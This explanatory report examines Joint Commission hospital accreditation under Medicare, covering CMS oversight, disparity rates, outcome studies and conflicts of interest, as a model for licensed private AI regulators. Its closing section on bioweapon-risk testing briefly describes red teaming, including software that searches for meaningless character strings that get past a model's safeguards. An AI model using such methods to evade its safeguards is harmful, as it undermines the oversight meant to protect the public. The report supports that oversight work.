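# Joint Commission hospital accreditation as a model for licensed private AI regulators

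## How does a private hospital inspection come to count as Medicare compliance?

The Joint Commission is a private nonprofit organization that inspects hospitals in the United States and accredits those that meet its standards. Medicare, the federal health insurance program for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities, pays only hospitals that meet federal health and safety rules. For most purposes, Joint Commission accreditation counts as proof that a hospital meets those rules. The US government has therefore relied since 1965 on a private inspector that hospitals choose and pay. People who design oversight for AI look at this case because several proposals would have governments license private bodies to check AI companies in a similar way. The Joint Commission now offers health care organizations an AI certification, and its leaders explained the certification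 to Olsen in *Can certification help solve healthcare’s AI governance gap?* (2026).

### From a surgeons' standard to federal law

The medical profession began the inspection of American hospitals. In 1918 the American College of Surgeons set a Minimum Standard of five requirements. One required hospitals to have an organized staff of licensed medical graduates who would together write the rules for the hospital's work. The College estimated that the share of hospitals meeting the standard rose from 20 percent to 90 percent by 1935, according to the National Health Policy Forum's 2005 policy brief *Hospital Oversight in Medicare*.

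The College eventually wanted others to share the burden. On December 15, 1951, it joined with the American College of Physicians, the American Hospital Association, the American Medical Association and the Canadian Medical Association to create the Joint Commission on Accreditation of Hospitals (Alpert, Li and Ham, *Memo on The Joint Commission*, 2022). The Canadians left in 1959, and the American Dental Association joined in 1979. The member associations kept control of the board. In 2005 they held 21 of its 28 seats, including seven for the American Hospital Association, the trade body of the hospitals under inspection. Consumer representatives held six.

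When Congress created Medicare in 1965, the Joint Commission already accredited about 60 percent of the country's hospitals, and the new program needed as many hospitals as it could get. Congress wrote the Joint Commission into the statute by name. Hospitals it accredited qualified automatically, while others needed a government inspection. The health department also adopted the Joint Commission's standards as the first Conditions of Participation, the federal health and safety rules that a hospital must meet before Medicare will pay it. Alpert and colleagues point out that the 1965 law barred federal requirements for hospitals from exceeding the Joint Commission's. In 1966 the department gave the American Osteopathic Association's smaller program the same standing, but it did so by regulation, so the department could revoke it.

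Critics complained almost immediately that some standards were too low to mean anything and that inspections were too rare, and lawsuits challenged the government's right to delegate the job at all. Congress responded in 1972 by giving the secretary of the health department the power to set higher standards than the Joint Commission's, inspect a random sample of accredited hospitals each year, investigate complaints, and withdraw the benefit of accreditation from hospitals that broke the federal rules. The government could now check individual hospitals, but it still had little control over the Joint Commission itself, whose hospital program, unlike its competitors', never came up for renewal.

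Until 2008, Joint Commission accreditation automatically counted as Medicare compliance. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, recommended giving the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) the same authority over the Joint Commission that it had over competing accreditors. CMS is the federal agency that runs Medicare and approves accrediting organizations. The Joint Commission criticized the audit's methods but said it had no objection to the change. A first bill failed, but in a Medicare law of July 15, 2008, Congress removed the clause that gave Joint Commission accreditation its automatic effect. According to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *Effect of accreditation*, the secretary of health and human services could recognize the Joint Commission on whatever conditions the secretary chose, and the change applied to accreditations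 granted from 24 months after the law's enactment. Since then the Joint Commission has had to apply to CMS for approval, as its competitors do.

### The procedure today

The legal basis is section 1865 of the Social Security Act, which appears in full in the Social Security Administration's *Effect of Accreditation*. The secretary first decides whether accreditation by a particular accrediting organization, a private body that inspects health care providers against its own standards, shows that a hospital meets or exceeds all the applicable Medicare conditions. After finding that it does, the secretary "shall treat" every hospital the organization accredits as meeting those conditions. The government therefore mostly evaluates the accrediting organization, and evaluates individual hospitals only in exceptional cases.

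CMS first writes the Conditions of Participation. In 2003 there were 22 of them for hospitals, on subjects such as nursing, infection control and the physical building, and each is divided into more detailed standards. A hospital can fall short on a standard and still comply with the condition. A condition-level deficiency substantially limits the hospital's capacity to give adequate care or harms patients' health and safety, and the hospital can lose its place in Medicare because of it.

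An accrediting organization that wants its inspections to count must show that its requirements are at least as strict as Medicare's conditions. It may require more of hospitals than Medicare does. The regulations, in eCFR's *Survey, Certification, and Enforcement Procedures*, require it to submit a table matching each Medicare condition with the exact wording of its own requirement, its instructions to inspectors, evidence that its methods are comparable to those of state inspectors, its policies on conflicts of interest, and its three latest audited financial statements. CMS must announce a complete application within 60 days, give the public at least 30 days to comment, and decide within 210 days. An approval can last up to six years.

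The hospital chooses an approved accreditor and pays its fee. The accreditor's inspectors, called surveyors, must arrive unannounced and must return within 36 months. (Until 2006 the Joint Commission scheduled its surveys in advance.) In a Joint Commission survey, as the National Health Policy Forum described it in 2005, the team met managers and caregivers, read medical records, toured the building, and traced selected patients' paths from one department to the next. The hospital then had 45 days to correct what the team had found before accreditation took effect. If it failed to, it moved in stages toward denial. Under current regulations, if surveyors find "immediate jeopardy", a breach that has caused or is likely to cause serious injury or death, the accreditor must notify CMS within two business days.

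If the hospital passes, the accreditor recommends it to CMS for deemed status, which means the hospital is legally treated as meeting the Conditions of Participation without a routine government inspection. CMS makes the formal decision, relying on the accreditor's inspection and confirming that the hospital meets the other requirements for joining Medicare. CMS receives data from each survey and can ask for the latest full report. The public generally cannot see the report, because in 1984 Congress barred the secretary of health and human services from disclosing hospital accreditation surveys. In 1989 it made an exception for surveys that relate to an enforcement action.

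Government inspectors can still enter an accredited hospital in two ways. One is the validation survey, in which state inspectors under contract to CMS check the accreditor's work by doing their own full inspection within 60 days of the accreditor's. CMS then calculates a disparity rate from the serious deficiencies the accreditor missed. The sample has been small, with 71 hospitals in fiscal year 2003, 14 of them in a pilot of visits midway between accreditation surveys. One hospital executive told the Forum that the Joint Commission had sent three surveyors for three days, while the government sent nine for five days. That is one hospital's experience, but it suggests that the two inspections were not equally thorough. CMS suspended these follow-up inspections during the COVID-19 pandemic and had not resumed them when it issued *Medicare Program; Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations*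 (2026). That rule takes effect in June 2027 and has state inspectors observe the accreditor's team at work instead.

Complaints are the other reason state inspectors visit accredited hospitals, and a much more common one. CMS commissioned 3,645 complaint surveys in Joint Commission hospitals in fiscal year 2003. Inspectors examine only the condition that the complaint concerns, unless they find reason to suspect a violation of another. A hospital found violating a condition loses its deemed status and comes under state supervision until it complies. In 2005, such a hospital had 23 days to remove an immediate danger to patients, or up to 90 days to fix a less serious problem, before it faced expulsion from Medicare.

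CMS can also discipline the accreditor, following the steps in eCFR's *Ongoing review of accrediting organizations*. If CMS finds substantial non-compliance, it opens a review and gives the accreditor up to 180 days to correct the problems. It can then impose probation for up to another 180 days, and after that withdraw approval. If an accreditor's continued approval would put patients in immediate jeopardy, CMS can withdraw it at once. The accreditor's hospitals keep their deemed status for 180 days after a withdrawal if they apply to another approved accreditor within 60 days. Otherwise, the state takes over their oversight. If the Joint Commission lost its approval, several thousand hospitals would have to apply to another accreditor within those 60 days, so withdrawal must be a difficult sanction for CMS to use.

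### The approvals of 2022 and 2025

Two recent renewals illustrate what CMS looks for. In the first, announced in a Federal Register notice dated April 27, 2022, CMS compared the Joint Commission's standards with the Conditions line by line and found ten places where the wording had to change. Some changes concerned paperwork. For example, the standards had to state that a hospital's institutional plan must cover capital spending for at least three years and identify the financing for each item above $600,000. Other changes affected patients more directly, such as one on patients' right to obtain their medical records by oral or written request.

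CMS also required six changes to how the Joint Commission inspected hospitals. The Joint Commission had to remove language that suggested time limits for parts of a survey, which might lead surveyors to leave a fire safety assessment unfinished. It also had to include contractors' services on a hospital's campus and train its surveyors in how severely to cite a hospital's governing body when they find deficiencies. The Joint Commission made all the changes before CMS announced its decision. Even so, CMS approved it for only three years, from July 15, 2022 to July 15, 2025, because pandemic travel restrictions had prevented CMS staff from watching a Joint Commission team survey a hospital.

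By the next round CMS had been able to watch one. CMS's *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Application From The Joint Commission* (2025), which appeared on June 23, 2025, lists no corrections to the standards and six to the survey process. Several concern the thoroughness of inspection:

- Surveyors must cover all of a hospital's inpatient locations, where a representative sample would not be enough.
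- They must inspect every smoke and fire barrier completely.
- They must hold outpatient surgery departments to the relevant chapters of the fire safety code, however few patients those departments treat.
- Only surveyors with fire safety qualifications may carry out the fire safety part of a survey, at every location.

A fifth item dealt with which locations belong to the hospital under survey. The last item required the Joint Commission to review its policies on citing hospital leadership, a subject on which CMS had asked for more training three years before. The new term is five years, to July 15, 2030.

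In public comments on the Joint Commission's 2025 application, several commenters asked CMS to stop it from imposing fire safety and maintenance requirements stricter than the federal ones, saying the stricter requirements cost hospitals money. CMS replied that an accreditor may exceed the federal requirements. Another commenter supported the approval but asked for a more transparent survey process and stronger safeguards against conflicts of interest. CMS agreed with both aims and pointed to its existing review of accreditors' conflict-of-interest policies.

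Both notices record a negotiation in which faults were fixed before CMS gave its approval. They are good evidence that CMS reads the standards closely, but weaker evidence of what happens on an ordinary survey, because CMS examined mainly documents and, in 2025, observed one hospital visit.

### The alternatives, and why most hospitals choose accreditation

Joint Commission accreditation is optional. A hospital can instead ask its state agency for an inspection, which CMS pays for, or use another approved accreditor. Alpert and colleagues list three rivals for general hospitals: DNV, a company with Norwegian origins in ship standards, which won approval in September 2008; the Center for Improvement in Healthcare Quality; and the Accreditation Commission for Health Care, which merged in 2020 with the program founded by osteopaths. In a memo to state inspectors, CMS (2026) counts nine approved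 accreditors, but that number includes accreditors of hospices, home health agencies, surgical centers and other facilities as well as hospitals. Together the nine survey more than 9,000 providers a year, according to a CMS fact sheet (2026).

The Joint Commission has remained the dominant hospital accreditor. In 2003, 4,671 of the 5,585 US hospitals were accredited, more than 80 percent of them by the Joint Commission. The end of its statutory privilege let competitors in, but Alpert and colleagues, who charted CMS data for fiscal years 2014 to 2019, found that it still dominated and that its position had barely changed over those years.

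Hospitals choose Joint Commission accreditation partly out of habit and for its reputation, but also for practical reasons. Many states accept it for their own hospital licenses, so one inspection can count for both Medicare and the state, although California and New Jersey generally send their own inspectors. In 2005 the National Health Policy Forum reported that a hospital needed Joint Commission accreditation to win approval for a residency program, in which new doctors train, and that some hospitals thought it helped them to borrow. State agencies had little capacity to spare because nursing homes took up most of their inspectors' time. If a hospital chose the state route, inspectors had no fixed schedule for returning after the first inspection and were likely to come back only if someone complained.

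The Joint Commission's fees do not look large for a big hospital. For the three-year cycle that began in 2005, it charged a small hospital $6,250 and a large, full-service one $26,000 on average, or less than $9,000 a year. The fees were a greater burden for small hospitals. When researchers asked administrators of unaccredited rural hospitals why their hospitals lacked accreditation, most gave cost as the main reason. Others said accreditation had no value in their market, or the Joint Commission's standards were unrealistic for hospitals their size.

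## Does Joint Commission accreditation find unsafe hospitals and improve care?

A hospital can have good commercial reasons to buy accreditation whether or not it protects patients. To judge whether it does, we need to know whether surveyors notice serious deficiencies when they visit, and whether patients at accredited hospitals do better than patients elsewhere. Either could be true without the other. Surveyors might miss many deficiencies while hospitals still improve because they expect a visit, or surveyors might catch every violation of rules that have little to do with patient survival.

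### How much surveyors miss

The most detailed evidence on detection comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO) audit that preceded the 2008 change in the law. GAO's *Medicare* (2004) covers 500 validation surveys from fiscal years 2000 to 2002. State inspectors found serious deficiencies, meaning a failure to meet at least one Condition of Participation, in 157 of the 500 hospitals. The Joint Commission had found nothing comparable in 123 of those 157 (78 percent).

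Joint Commission surveyors did slightly better when measured by deficiencies rather than hospitals, missing 167 of 241, or 69 percent. Just over half of the missed deficiencies concerned the physical environment, which includes fire safety. Since 1995 the Joint Commission had let hospitals assess their own compliance with the fire code. At one Alabama hospital, state inspectors found exits without emergency lighting and a sprinkler system that had missed its annual inspection. The other 80 missed deficiencies concerned care itself and made up about 60 percent of all the care deficiencies. At a Texas hospital, Joint Commission surveyors overlooked unlawful handling of drugs and nursing care that fell outside accepted practice.

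The Joint Commission called the findings misleading. Its president, Dennis O'Leary, said the most important fact was that the hospitals complied with 98 percent of Medicare's requirements (American Medical News, 2004). That figure is correct, since state inspectors checked 22 conditions at each of 500 hospitals and found 241 failures in 11,000 checks, or about 2 percent. But a single failure can endanger many patients, and the figure measures only the hospitals' compliance. It would be the same whether the Joint Commission's surveyors had found every deficiency or none.

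The Joint Commission had better arguments about the comparison itself. Conditions can change between two visits, the Joint Commission was still phasing in some new requirements, and state inspectors interpret Medicare's conditions differently. CMS had tried to account for changes between visits. Two specialists compared each pair of findings and considered whether the deficiency had probably existed during the Joint Commission's visit, and CMS then heard the Joint Commission's objections. But the specialists relied on professional judgment, without a written protocol.

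Inspectors clearly judge differently from state to state. Those in California, Illinois and Ohio found serious deficiencies in more than 45 percent of their validation surveys, those in Florida and New York in less than 10 percent, and those in Louisiana in none. The hospitals themselves are unlikely to have varied that much. GAO also warned that its results described only the 500 hospitals, because CMS had not chosen them in a way that supports conclusions about all accredited hospitals.

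Another objection was that GAO gave no credit for deficiencies that the Joint Commission found and state inspectors did not. GAO answered that hospitals might have corrected these before the state arrived. That seems right, but it also helps the Joint Commission's case, since surveys are meant to get hospitals to correct deficiencies. The 78 percent is therefore the share the Joint Commission had missed among hospitals that were still deficient when the state came, not among all deficient hospitals. Even so, differences of timing and judgment would have to be very large to explain why the Joint Commission missed 123 of 157 hospitals.

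### What the disparity rate measures

CMS summarizes these comparisons as the disparity rate, which is the number of hospitals where the accreditor missed a serious deficiency divided by the number of hospitals in the sample, including those with nothing wrong. If state inspectors visit 100 hospitals and find 40 deficient, and the accreditor had missed 35 of those 40, the disparity rate is 35 percent, even though the accreditor missed 87.5 percent of the deficient hospitals. The table shows this invented example alongside two cases from GAO.

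| Case | Hospitals sampled | Found deficient by the state | Missed by the accreditor | Disparity rate | Share of deficient hospitals missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 100 | 40 | 35 | 35% | 87.5% |
| GAO's sample, 2000–2002 | 500 | 157 | 123 | 24.6% | 78% |
| GAO's hypothetical case | 79 | 14 | 14 | 18% | 100% |

In the last case, the accreditor misses every deficient hospital but stays below 20 percent, the threshold at which CMS could then open a review of an accreditor. A CMS official told GAO that the threshold had no empirical basis and reflected what CMS thought Congress would accept. The Joint Commission exceeded the threshold in all three years, but its special legal status at the time prevented CMS from acting.

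More recent rates are higher. CMS's June 2026 rule on accreditors gives an average disparity rate for hospitals of 42 percent in fiscal year 2019, down five percentage points from the year before. The figure covers all approved hospital accreditors, not just the Joint Commission. It is also not strictly comparable with GAO's, because CMS now counts a whole survey as a miss if the accreditor overlooked one serious deficiency, even if it found others. The kinds of deficiency that accreditors missed had changed little. Plunkett's *2020 Report to Congress* lists the physical environment, fire safety, infection control and patients' rights as the areas where they missed the most.

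These numbers are old, though the program still certifies most hospitals. CMS released its fiscal year 2022 report in September 2025, according to MLO's *A summary of the CMS report to congress* (2025), but the follow-up inspections used to calculate the usual hospital rate had stopped during the pandemic. Before the pandemic, CMS had already cut its target for these inspections from about 5 percent of Joint Commission hospitals a year to about 1 percent. GAO calculated that the smaller sample would widen the margin of error on a typical estimate from 6 percentage points to more than 11.

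### Whether patients do better

In *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (*The BMJ*, 2018), Lam, Figueroa and colleagues examined whether accreditation improves care. They compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that relied on state inspections, using records of about 4.2 million patients aged 65 and over. The patients were admitted for one of 15 common medical conditions or six common kinds of surgery.

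Among the medical patients, 10.2 percent died within 30 days at accredited hospitals and 10.6 percent at state-inspected ones, a difference that did not meet the researchers' preset standard for statistical significance. Deaths after surgery were equal, at 2.4 percent. Readmissions of medical patients within 30 days were significantly lower at accredited hospitals, at 22.4 percent against 23.2 percent, but readmissions of surgical patients did not clearly differ. Patients rated their experience slightly higher at state-inspected hospitals, with 3.4 stars against 3.2. The researchers also found no advantage for the Joint Commission over lesser-known accreditors. Commins (2018)LED his report, *Patient Outcomes No Better For Joint Commission–Accredited Hospitals Than Peers*, with that result.

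This observational study compared hospitals that had chosen their own form of inspection. Ashish Jha, a co-author, said that large, wealthy hospitals were more likely to have Joint Commission accreditation and that people expected them to have better outcomes. "We've put a lot of faith and resources into accreditation," he added, in comments that Advisory Board (2018) reprinted. If wealth helps hospitals and the statistical adjustments did not remove all of its effect, the comparison should make accreditation look more effective than it is, which makes the small differences more disappointing.

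The study compares private inspection with public inspection, because government inspectors had visited the hospitals in the comparison group. It therefore cannot show that inspection is useless, since both kinds may prevent harm that would occur without any inspection. Comparing the two is the right way to judge whether a government loses anything by relying on accreditors. Older patients fared about equally well under either system, which counts against claims that accreditation brings superior care and against claims that it leaves patients in much greater danger.

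Supporters of accreditation cite a larger literature. Pellegrini (2019), replying to the study in a column for the American College of Surgeons, counted 170 published articles with statistical analyses, of which 135 favored accreditation or certification, 22 were neutral, nine had mixed results and four were negative. The count is weak evidence because it gives a small study the same weight as one of four million patients and mixes whole-hospital accreditation with narrower certification programs. Pellegrini also argued, fairly, that researchers should measure the outcomes accreditation is meant to improve. Some of the favorable research concerns how care is given. AHRQ PSNet's *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (2018), a summary on a federal patient safety site, notes that earlier work had found Joint Commission hospitals performing better on measures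 of care quality. A hospital can improve on such measures without a visible change in deaths.

Comparing each hospital with itself over time avoids some of the problem of comparing unlike hospitals. AHRQ PSNet's *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals* (2018) describes a study by Barnett, Olenski and Jena that did this for Medicare admissions at 1,984 hospitals between 2008 and 2012. The study covered admissions from three weeks before an unannounced Joint Commission survey to three weeks after it. Thirty-day mortality was 7.03 percent for patients admitted during the survey week and 7.21 percent for those admitted in the surrounding weeks. The gap was wider in major teaching hospitals, where the rates were 5.93 and 6.41 percent.

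The most likely explanation is that staff worked more carefully while surveyors were in the building, although the data do not show what they did differently. The improvement is evidence that inspection can affect patients, but it ended when the surveyors left, so it is poor evidence of a lasting effect. It also suggests that even surveyors who arrive unannounced see somewhat better care than the hospital usually provides.

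### Conflicts of interest, and whether they change results

One possible reason for missed deficiencies is capture, in which a regulator serves those it regulates instead of the public. There are grounds to suspect it because hospitals choose and pay their accreditor and can move to a competitor if they are unhappy with a survey. Hospitals' and physicians' associations also controlled the Joint Commission's board in 2005. CMS wrote in 2026 that accreditors' board members in most cases have ties to facilities the accreditor inspects, and that many are senior managers there.

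Consulting is a second source of money. Joint Commission Resources, a nonprofit affiliate founded in 1986, sells hospitals advice. *Hospital Accreditation* (2006), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, examined the relationship between the two organizations. Across the industry, accreditors' consulting includes mock surveys, reviews of hospital policies and help correcting weaknesses. People who wrote to CMS about the practice worried that an accreditor might overlook deficiencies at a client hospital to make its advice look effective, or exaggerate them to sell more advice. Accreditors replied that they kept the two businesses apart with internal firewalls, and that hospitals learn best from the people who wrote the standards.

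The *Wall Street Journal* reported in September 2017 that about 350 hospitals had held Joint Commission accreditation in 2014 while violating Medicare's rules, and that the Joint Commission had revoked accreditation from fewer than 1 percent of the hospitals found out of compliance. CMS opened an investigation in response. In March 2018 the House Energy and Commerce Committee began its own inquiry and asked CMS and the hospital accreditors for information.

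The Joint Commission may rarely revoke accreditation because it protects its customers, or because hospitals usually fix their problems before the final sanction, as they are supposed to. Accreditors tend to describe their role as partly educational, and closing a hospital's path to Medicare payment can hurt patients who have no other hospital nearby. The revocation figure alone doesn't show which explanation is right. Repeated serious violations at the same accredited hospitals would be better evidence, and the *Journal* reported that many of the hospitals had further violations in later years.

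There is much less evidence that conflicts of interest changed survey results. In December 2018 CMS asked for comments on what information could prove or refute a link between buying consulting and receiving preferential treatment. The 128 comments divided about evenly over whether there was a conflict. Accreditors and the facilities that used their consulting mostly saw none, while individuals, provider associations, medical advocacy groups and one accreditor saw one. In its rule CMS argued mainly from incentives, but it also described two recent cases in which a surveyor worked for a facility that the surveyor's own organization accredited. In one, the surveyor held an administrative post at a rehabilitation facility under survey, and the accreditor had not told CMS. CMS did not report that either of these clear conflicts had altered a survey's findings.

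A direct test would compare missed deficiencies at hospitals that bought consulting with those at similar hospitals that did not. Without that test, the disparity rates offer only weak evidence that payment is not the full explanation. Home health agencies also pay their accreditors, yet their disparity rate in fiscal year 2019 was 8 percent, against 42 percent for hospitals. Hospitals are more complicated and have large buildings with many fire safety rules to check, so surveyors have more to miss. Short visits and reliance on hospitals' own fire safety assessments could also cause many of the missed deficiencies without any favoritism.

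### The 2026 rule

CMS proposed new rules for accreditors in February 2024 and published the final version on June 16, 2026. It was concerned about conflicts of interest and other failures. For example, some providers had kept their accreditation after Medicare expelled them, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CMS tightens oversight of accreditation facilities, limits fee-based consulting*.

The rule first defines "unannounced": from June 2027, a facility may learn of a survey only when the team arrives. Surveys already had to be unannounced, but some accreditors gave up to an hour's notice, and some facilities told CMS that they knew when to expect a visit. An accreditor might come in the same week of every cycle, let the facility block out dates, or reveal the timing by calling about an unpaid bill. Hospitals objected that impostors had posed as surveyors, and one commenter said the Joint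 Commission sent surveyors' photographs and biographies ahead. CMS answered that state inspectors show their credentials at the door. Another commenter asked for 24 hours' notice, but CMS refused because a hospital could use the time to bring in extra staff or clean neglected areas.

The limits on consulting are narrower than a ban. An accreditor may not sell consulting to a facility it accredits:

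- before the facility's first accreditation survey;
- during the 12 months before the next one;
- in response to a complaint that the accreditor itself has received.

In a three-year cycle, this leaves two years in which the accreditor can both inspect a hospital and advise it for a fee. CMS reasoned that advice soon after a survey would lead to lasting corrections, while advice shortly before the next one would encourage quick fixes. Hospitals may hire independent consultants, or another accreditor, at any time. An accreditor that breaks the limits faces a review and could lose its approval. The rule bans consulting when the timing is most suspicious but still lets accreditors earn consulting fees from hospitals they inspect, so they will still have a reason to please those clients.

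Owners, surveyors and other employees also may not take part in surveying a facility in which they or close relatives have had an interest in the past two years. CMS had asked the public whether board members' ties to accredited hospitals were also a conflict, but the list of people barred from these surveys does not include board members.

CMS dropped a requirement in the 2024 proposal that accreditors file every surveyor's declaration of interests each year, which several accreditors had called burdensome. Accreditors must instead keep the declarations and provide them on request and whenever they apply for approval. CMS also now lets accreditors charge for general courses that do not amount to consulting for a particular facility, whereas the proposal had exempted only free instruction.

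The 2024 proposal would have required accreditors to adopt the exact wording of Medicare's conditions as their minimum standards and to put their surveyors through CMS's online training. *CMS Finalizes Accrediting Organization Standards* (Slater, 2026), a summary for a hospital association, lists more uniform survey practices and training among the final rule's aims. CMS also proposed to replace the single disparity rate with two, one for outcomes and one for the survey process, and to require accreditors with poor scores to produce a public correction plan.

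The process measure fits the planned switch to observing accreditors' teams, which removes the old argument about what changed between two visits. But a team that knows it is being observed may miss less than it would on an ordinary day. GAO had noticed this problem in nursing home inspections, where state surveyors may work more attentively when federal surveyors are watching.

### The Joint Commission's own reforms

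An earlier attempt to improve surveys had the same problem. In January 2004 the Joint Commission introduced a new survey process that included patient tracing. Before that, it had tested the process in 18 hospitals, and none passed without having to make corrections. Under the old process, 320 of 1,524 hospitals had passed without corrections in 2003. The Joint Commission took this as a sign that the new surveys found more problems. GAO was not persuaded, because the hospitals had volunteered or been picked by the Joint Commission, an observer from headquarters had accompanied each surveyor, and the Joint Commission had evaluated the results itself. The high disparity rates of 2018 and 2019 suggest that GAO was right to be cautious, although those rates also cover other accreditors.

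In June 2025 the Joint Commission announced its latest overhaul, Accreditation 360, which changes the standards more than the visits. Starting in January 2026, it removed 714 requirements for hospitals and replaced the National Patient Safety Goals with a shorter set of National Performance Goals. Fewer requirements could give surveyors more time to check Medicare's own conditions, where the validation surveys had found the gaps. But CMS had not resumed those surveys when the new standards took effect, so there is no disparity rate for testing their effect.

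## How would licensed private AI regulators work, and how far does the Joint Commission resemble them?

Several proposals would give private bodies a role in AI safety like the one accrediting organizations have in Medicare. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) sets out the model behind many of them, the regulatory market, in which a government sets the results it wants and licenses competing private regulators, and companies must buy the services of one of them. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) revised the proposal for the law journal *Jurimetrics*. Gillian Hadfield is a professor of AI alignment and governance at Johns Hopkins University. Jack Clark was at OpenAI when they released the first paper in December 2019 and now works at Anthropic, one of the companies such regulators would oversee.

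### The regulatory market

Officials often lack the technical knowledge to turn a demand such as "AI must be fair" into requirements that engineers can follow. Companies and industry standards bodies have more of that knowledge, but voters cannot hold them to account for the value judgments involved. The proposal is to address both problems with a regulatory market, in which the government decides what regulation must achieve and private regulators work out how to achieve it.

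The government can state its goals as numbers, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or as principles, such as keeping public confidence in road safety. A private regulator gets a license by showing that its methods meet those goals. Companies must then sign a contract with a licensed regulator, which can impose requirements on them and, if the government authorizes it, collect fines. Beyond inspections, a regulator of self-driving cars might collect data from the vehicles and use machine learning to detect dangerous behavior. Hadfield and Clark think governments are unlikely to build such tools themselves, but they expect the prospect of profit to draw in engineers and investors to build them.

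Companies can switch regulators, and they compare them on cost and efficiency. Every licensed regulator has to meet the same public goals, which is supposed to stop companies from shopping for leniency. The government enforces these goals by auditing results. For example, it could check whether one regulator's clients cause too many accidents, or sample banks' transactions for money laundering. It could then attach conditions to a regulator's license, suspend it or revoke it. The design depends on these audits, because if the government cannot tell a strict regulator from a lax one, the lax one can win customers by asking less of them.

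Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that private regulators might help their clients cheat. They also warn that an industry of two or three companies may be too small to support competing regulators. One regulator could come to dominate, switching could be expensive, or regulators could collude. Governments might underfund oversight, or respond to an accident by taking back control of the detailed rules. They would also still need their own technical experts, whom they already struggle to recruit. The proposed remedies include caps on market share and, in the 2019 paper, requiring regulators to hand over a client's test data when the client leaves. Rival regulators would have a reason to expose each other's cheating, and an agency might have to supervise five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies.

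### The precedents its designers chose

Neither the 2019 paper nor the 2026 article mentions the Joint Commission. The 2019 paper draws its lessons from four other cases, two of them failures.

The first failure involves the credit rating agencies, private companies that grade the risk of bonds. Investors originally paid for the ratings, but in the 1970s the agencies began charging bond issuers instead. US financial rules came to depend on the ratings, while the government barely supervised the agencies and shielded them from lawsuits over mistakes. The agencies rated the energy company Enron highly until it went bankrupt in 2001, and they gave top grades to many of the mortgage securities that collapsed in 2008.

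The other failure was in the certification of Boeing's aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let the company choose and manage the employees who certified its aircraft on the agency's behalf, and two of its 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019. Government auditors had warned in 2015 that FAA supervision was thin. One inspector, responsible for nearly 400 people doing such work at manufacturers, had reviewed the work of nine in a year. Unlike Boeing's certifiers, the Joint Commission is separate from the hospitals it inspects, so the rating agencies are the closer parallel.

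The third case, an international program for auditing makers of medical devices, looks more like hospital accreditation. Manufacturers pay a private auditor, regulators in five countries accept its report, and officials sit in on some audits to check the auditor's work. CMS will rely on the same kind of observation from 2027. Participation grew from 222 manufacturers in January 2017 to 2,711 in August 2018. This growth shows that companies liked having a single audit, but it doesn't show that devices became safer. Clark and Hadfield thought it was too early to judge.

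The last case, the regulation of lawyers in England and Wales, is the closest to a full regulatory market. Under a 2007 law, a public board approves the bodies that regulate lawyers, and there were nine when the paper appeared. Most had grown out of the old professional associations, and a lawyer who wanted to change regulator would have had to requalify in a different branch of the profession. As a result, the regulators competed little and made few changes to their methods. Congress also relied on an established organization in 1965, when it built Medicare's hospital inspections around the Joint Commission, which already dominated the field.

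Hadfield and Freedman also defend the idea in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, citing other precedents: the private body that regulates US stockbrokers, the association that writes fire codes and the organization that manages internet names. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that has turned the idea into model legislation.

### The two designs compared

| Feature | Regulatory market | Hospital accreditation |
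|---|---|---|
| What the government sets | Results, as numbers or principles | Detailed Conditions of Participation |
| Compulsion | Companies must hire a licensed regulator | Accreditation is optional, but Medicare pays only hospitals that meet its conditions |
| Public alternative | None in the basic model | Inspection by a state agency |
| Competitors | Several, with possible caps on market share | Four for general hospitals, one of them dominant |
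| Switching | Easy by design | Allowed, but state licensing and reputation favor the Joint Commission |
| Government checks | Audits of results | Repeat inspections until the pandemic, observation of accreditors' teams from 2027, and complaint inspections |
| Sanctions | Conditions, suspension or loss of license | Probation or loss of approval |

The first row shows the most important difference. CMS checks accreditors' requirements against its own. In a regulatory market, it might instead set a maximum rate of hospital infections and let accreditors decide how to meet it. The Joint Commission's record therefore cannot show whether licensing by results works. However, Lam and colleagues found that patients did no better at hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission than at those accredited by smaller organizations. The accreditors may be equally good, or their effects may be too small to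 detect among everything else that affects patients. In either case, a government that licensed them by results would have had little basis for distinguishing between them.

Hospitals that lose confidence in private accreditors can choose state inspection, whereas a company in a regulatory market would have to use a private regulator. Hadfield and Clark allow that a country could instead regulate from within government, perhaps at a higher cost. State inspection also gave Lam and colleagues a comparison group, and an agency that kept its own inspectors would find it easier to check private ones.

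Both systems share a weakness that Clark and Hadfield found in credit rating agencies, which is that a private evaluator becomes hard to remove once other institutions rely on it. Rules for banks, insurers and pension funds all referred to credit ratings, so the government could not credibly threaten to withdraw its approval of an agency. The Joint Commission is in much the same position, because thousands of hospitals and many state licensing systems depend on its accreditation. An AI regulator could become just as hard to remove if laws, insurance policies and government contracts all came to require its approval. A cap on market share would work best if the government imposed it before that happened.

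### Testing for bioweapon risk

Hadfield and Clark illustrate their proposal with the risk of someone using an advanced AI model to make a biological weapon. Companies already look for such dangers by red teaming, in which testers try to get a model to do harmful things. Under the proposal, the government would set a date by which every developer of a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable, must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company. A group of experts would grant the licenses. To get one, a company would have to show that its tests justify high confidence that even the best available attacks would not make a model a real help to terrorists seeking such weapons. The experts would decide what counts as "high confidence" and could revise their view as testing improved.

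The example fits the steps of deemed status fairly well. The experts' principle corresponds to the Conditions of Participation, and the red-teaming company applies to the experts as an accreditor applies to CMS. The developer chooses a licensed company and pays it. The company's testers attack the model by hand and with software, some of which searches for strings of apparently meaningless characters that get past a model's safeguards. If the model withstands the attacks, the government treats it as meeting the standard. Government testers then repeat the work on some models and count the serious weaknesses that the company missed. Hadfield and Clark let the experts decide how to evaluate licensed companies, so this example borrows the repeat tests from Medicare's validation surveys.

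The resemblance is weaker in the details. CMS can compare an accreditor's standards with Medicare's line by line, whereas the experts would rely on one broad principle and their own judgment. A hospital survey can remain valid for up to three years, but developers release new models much more often, and each one might need its own test.

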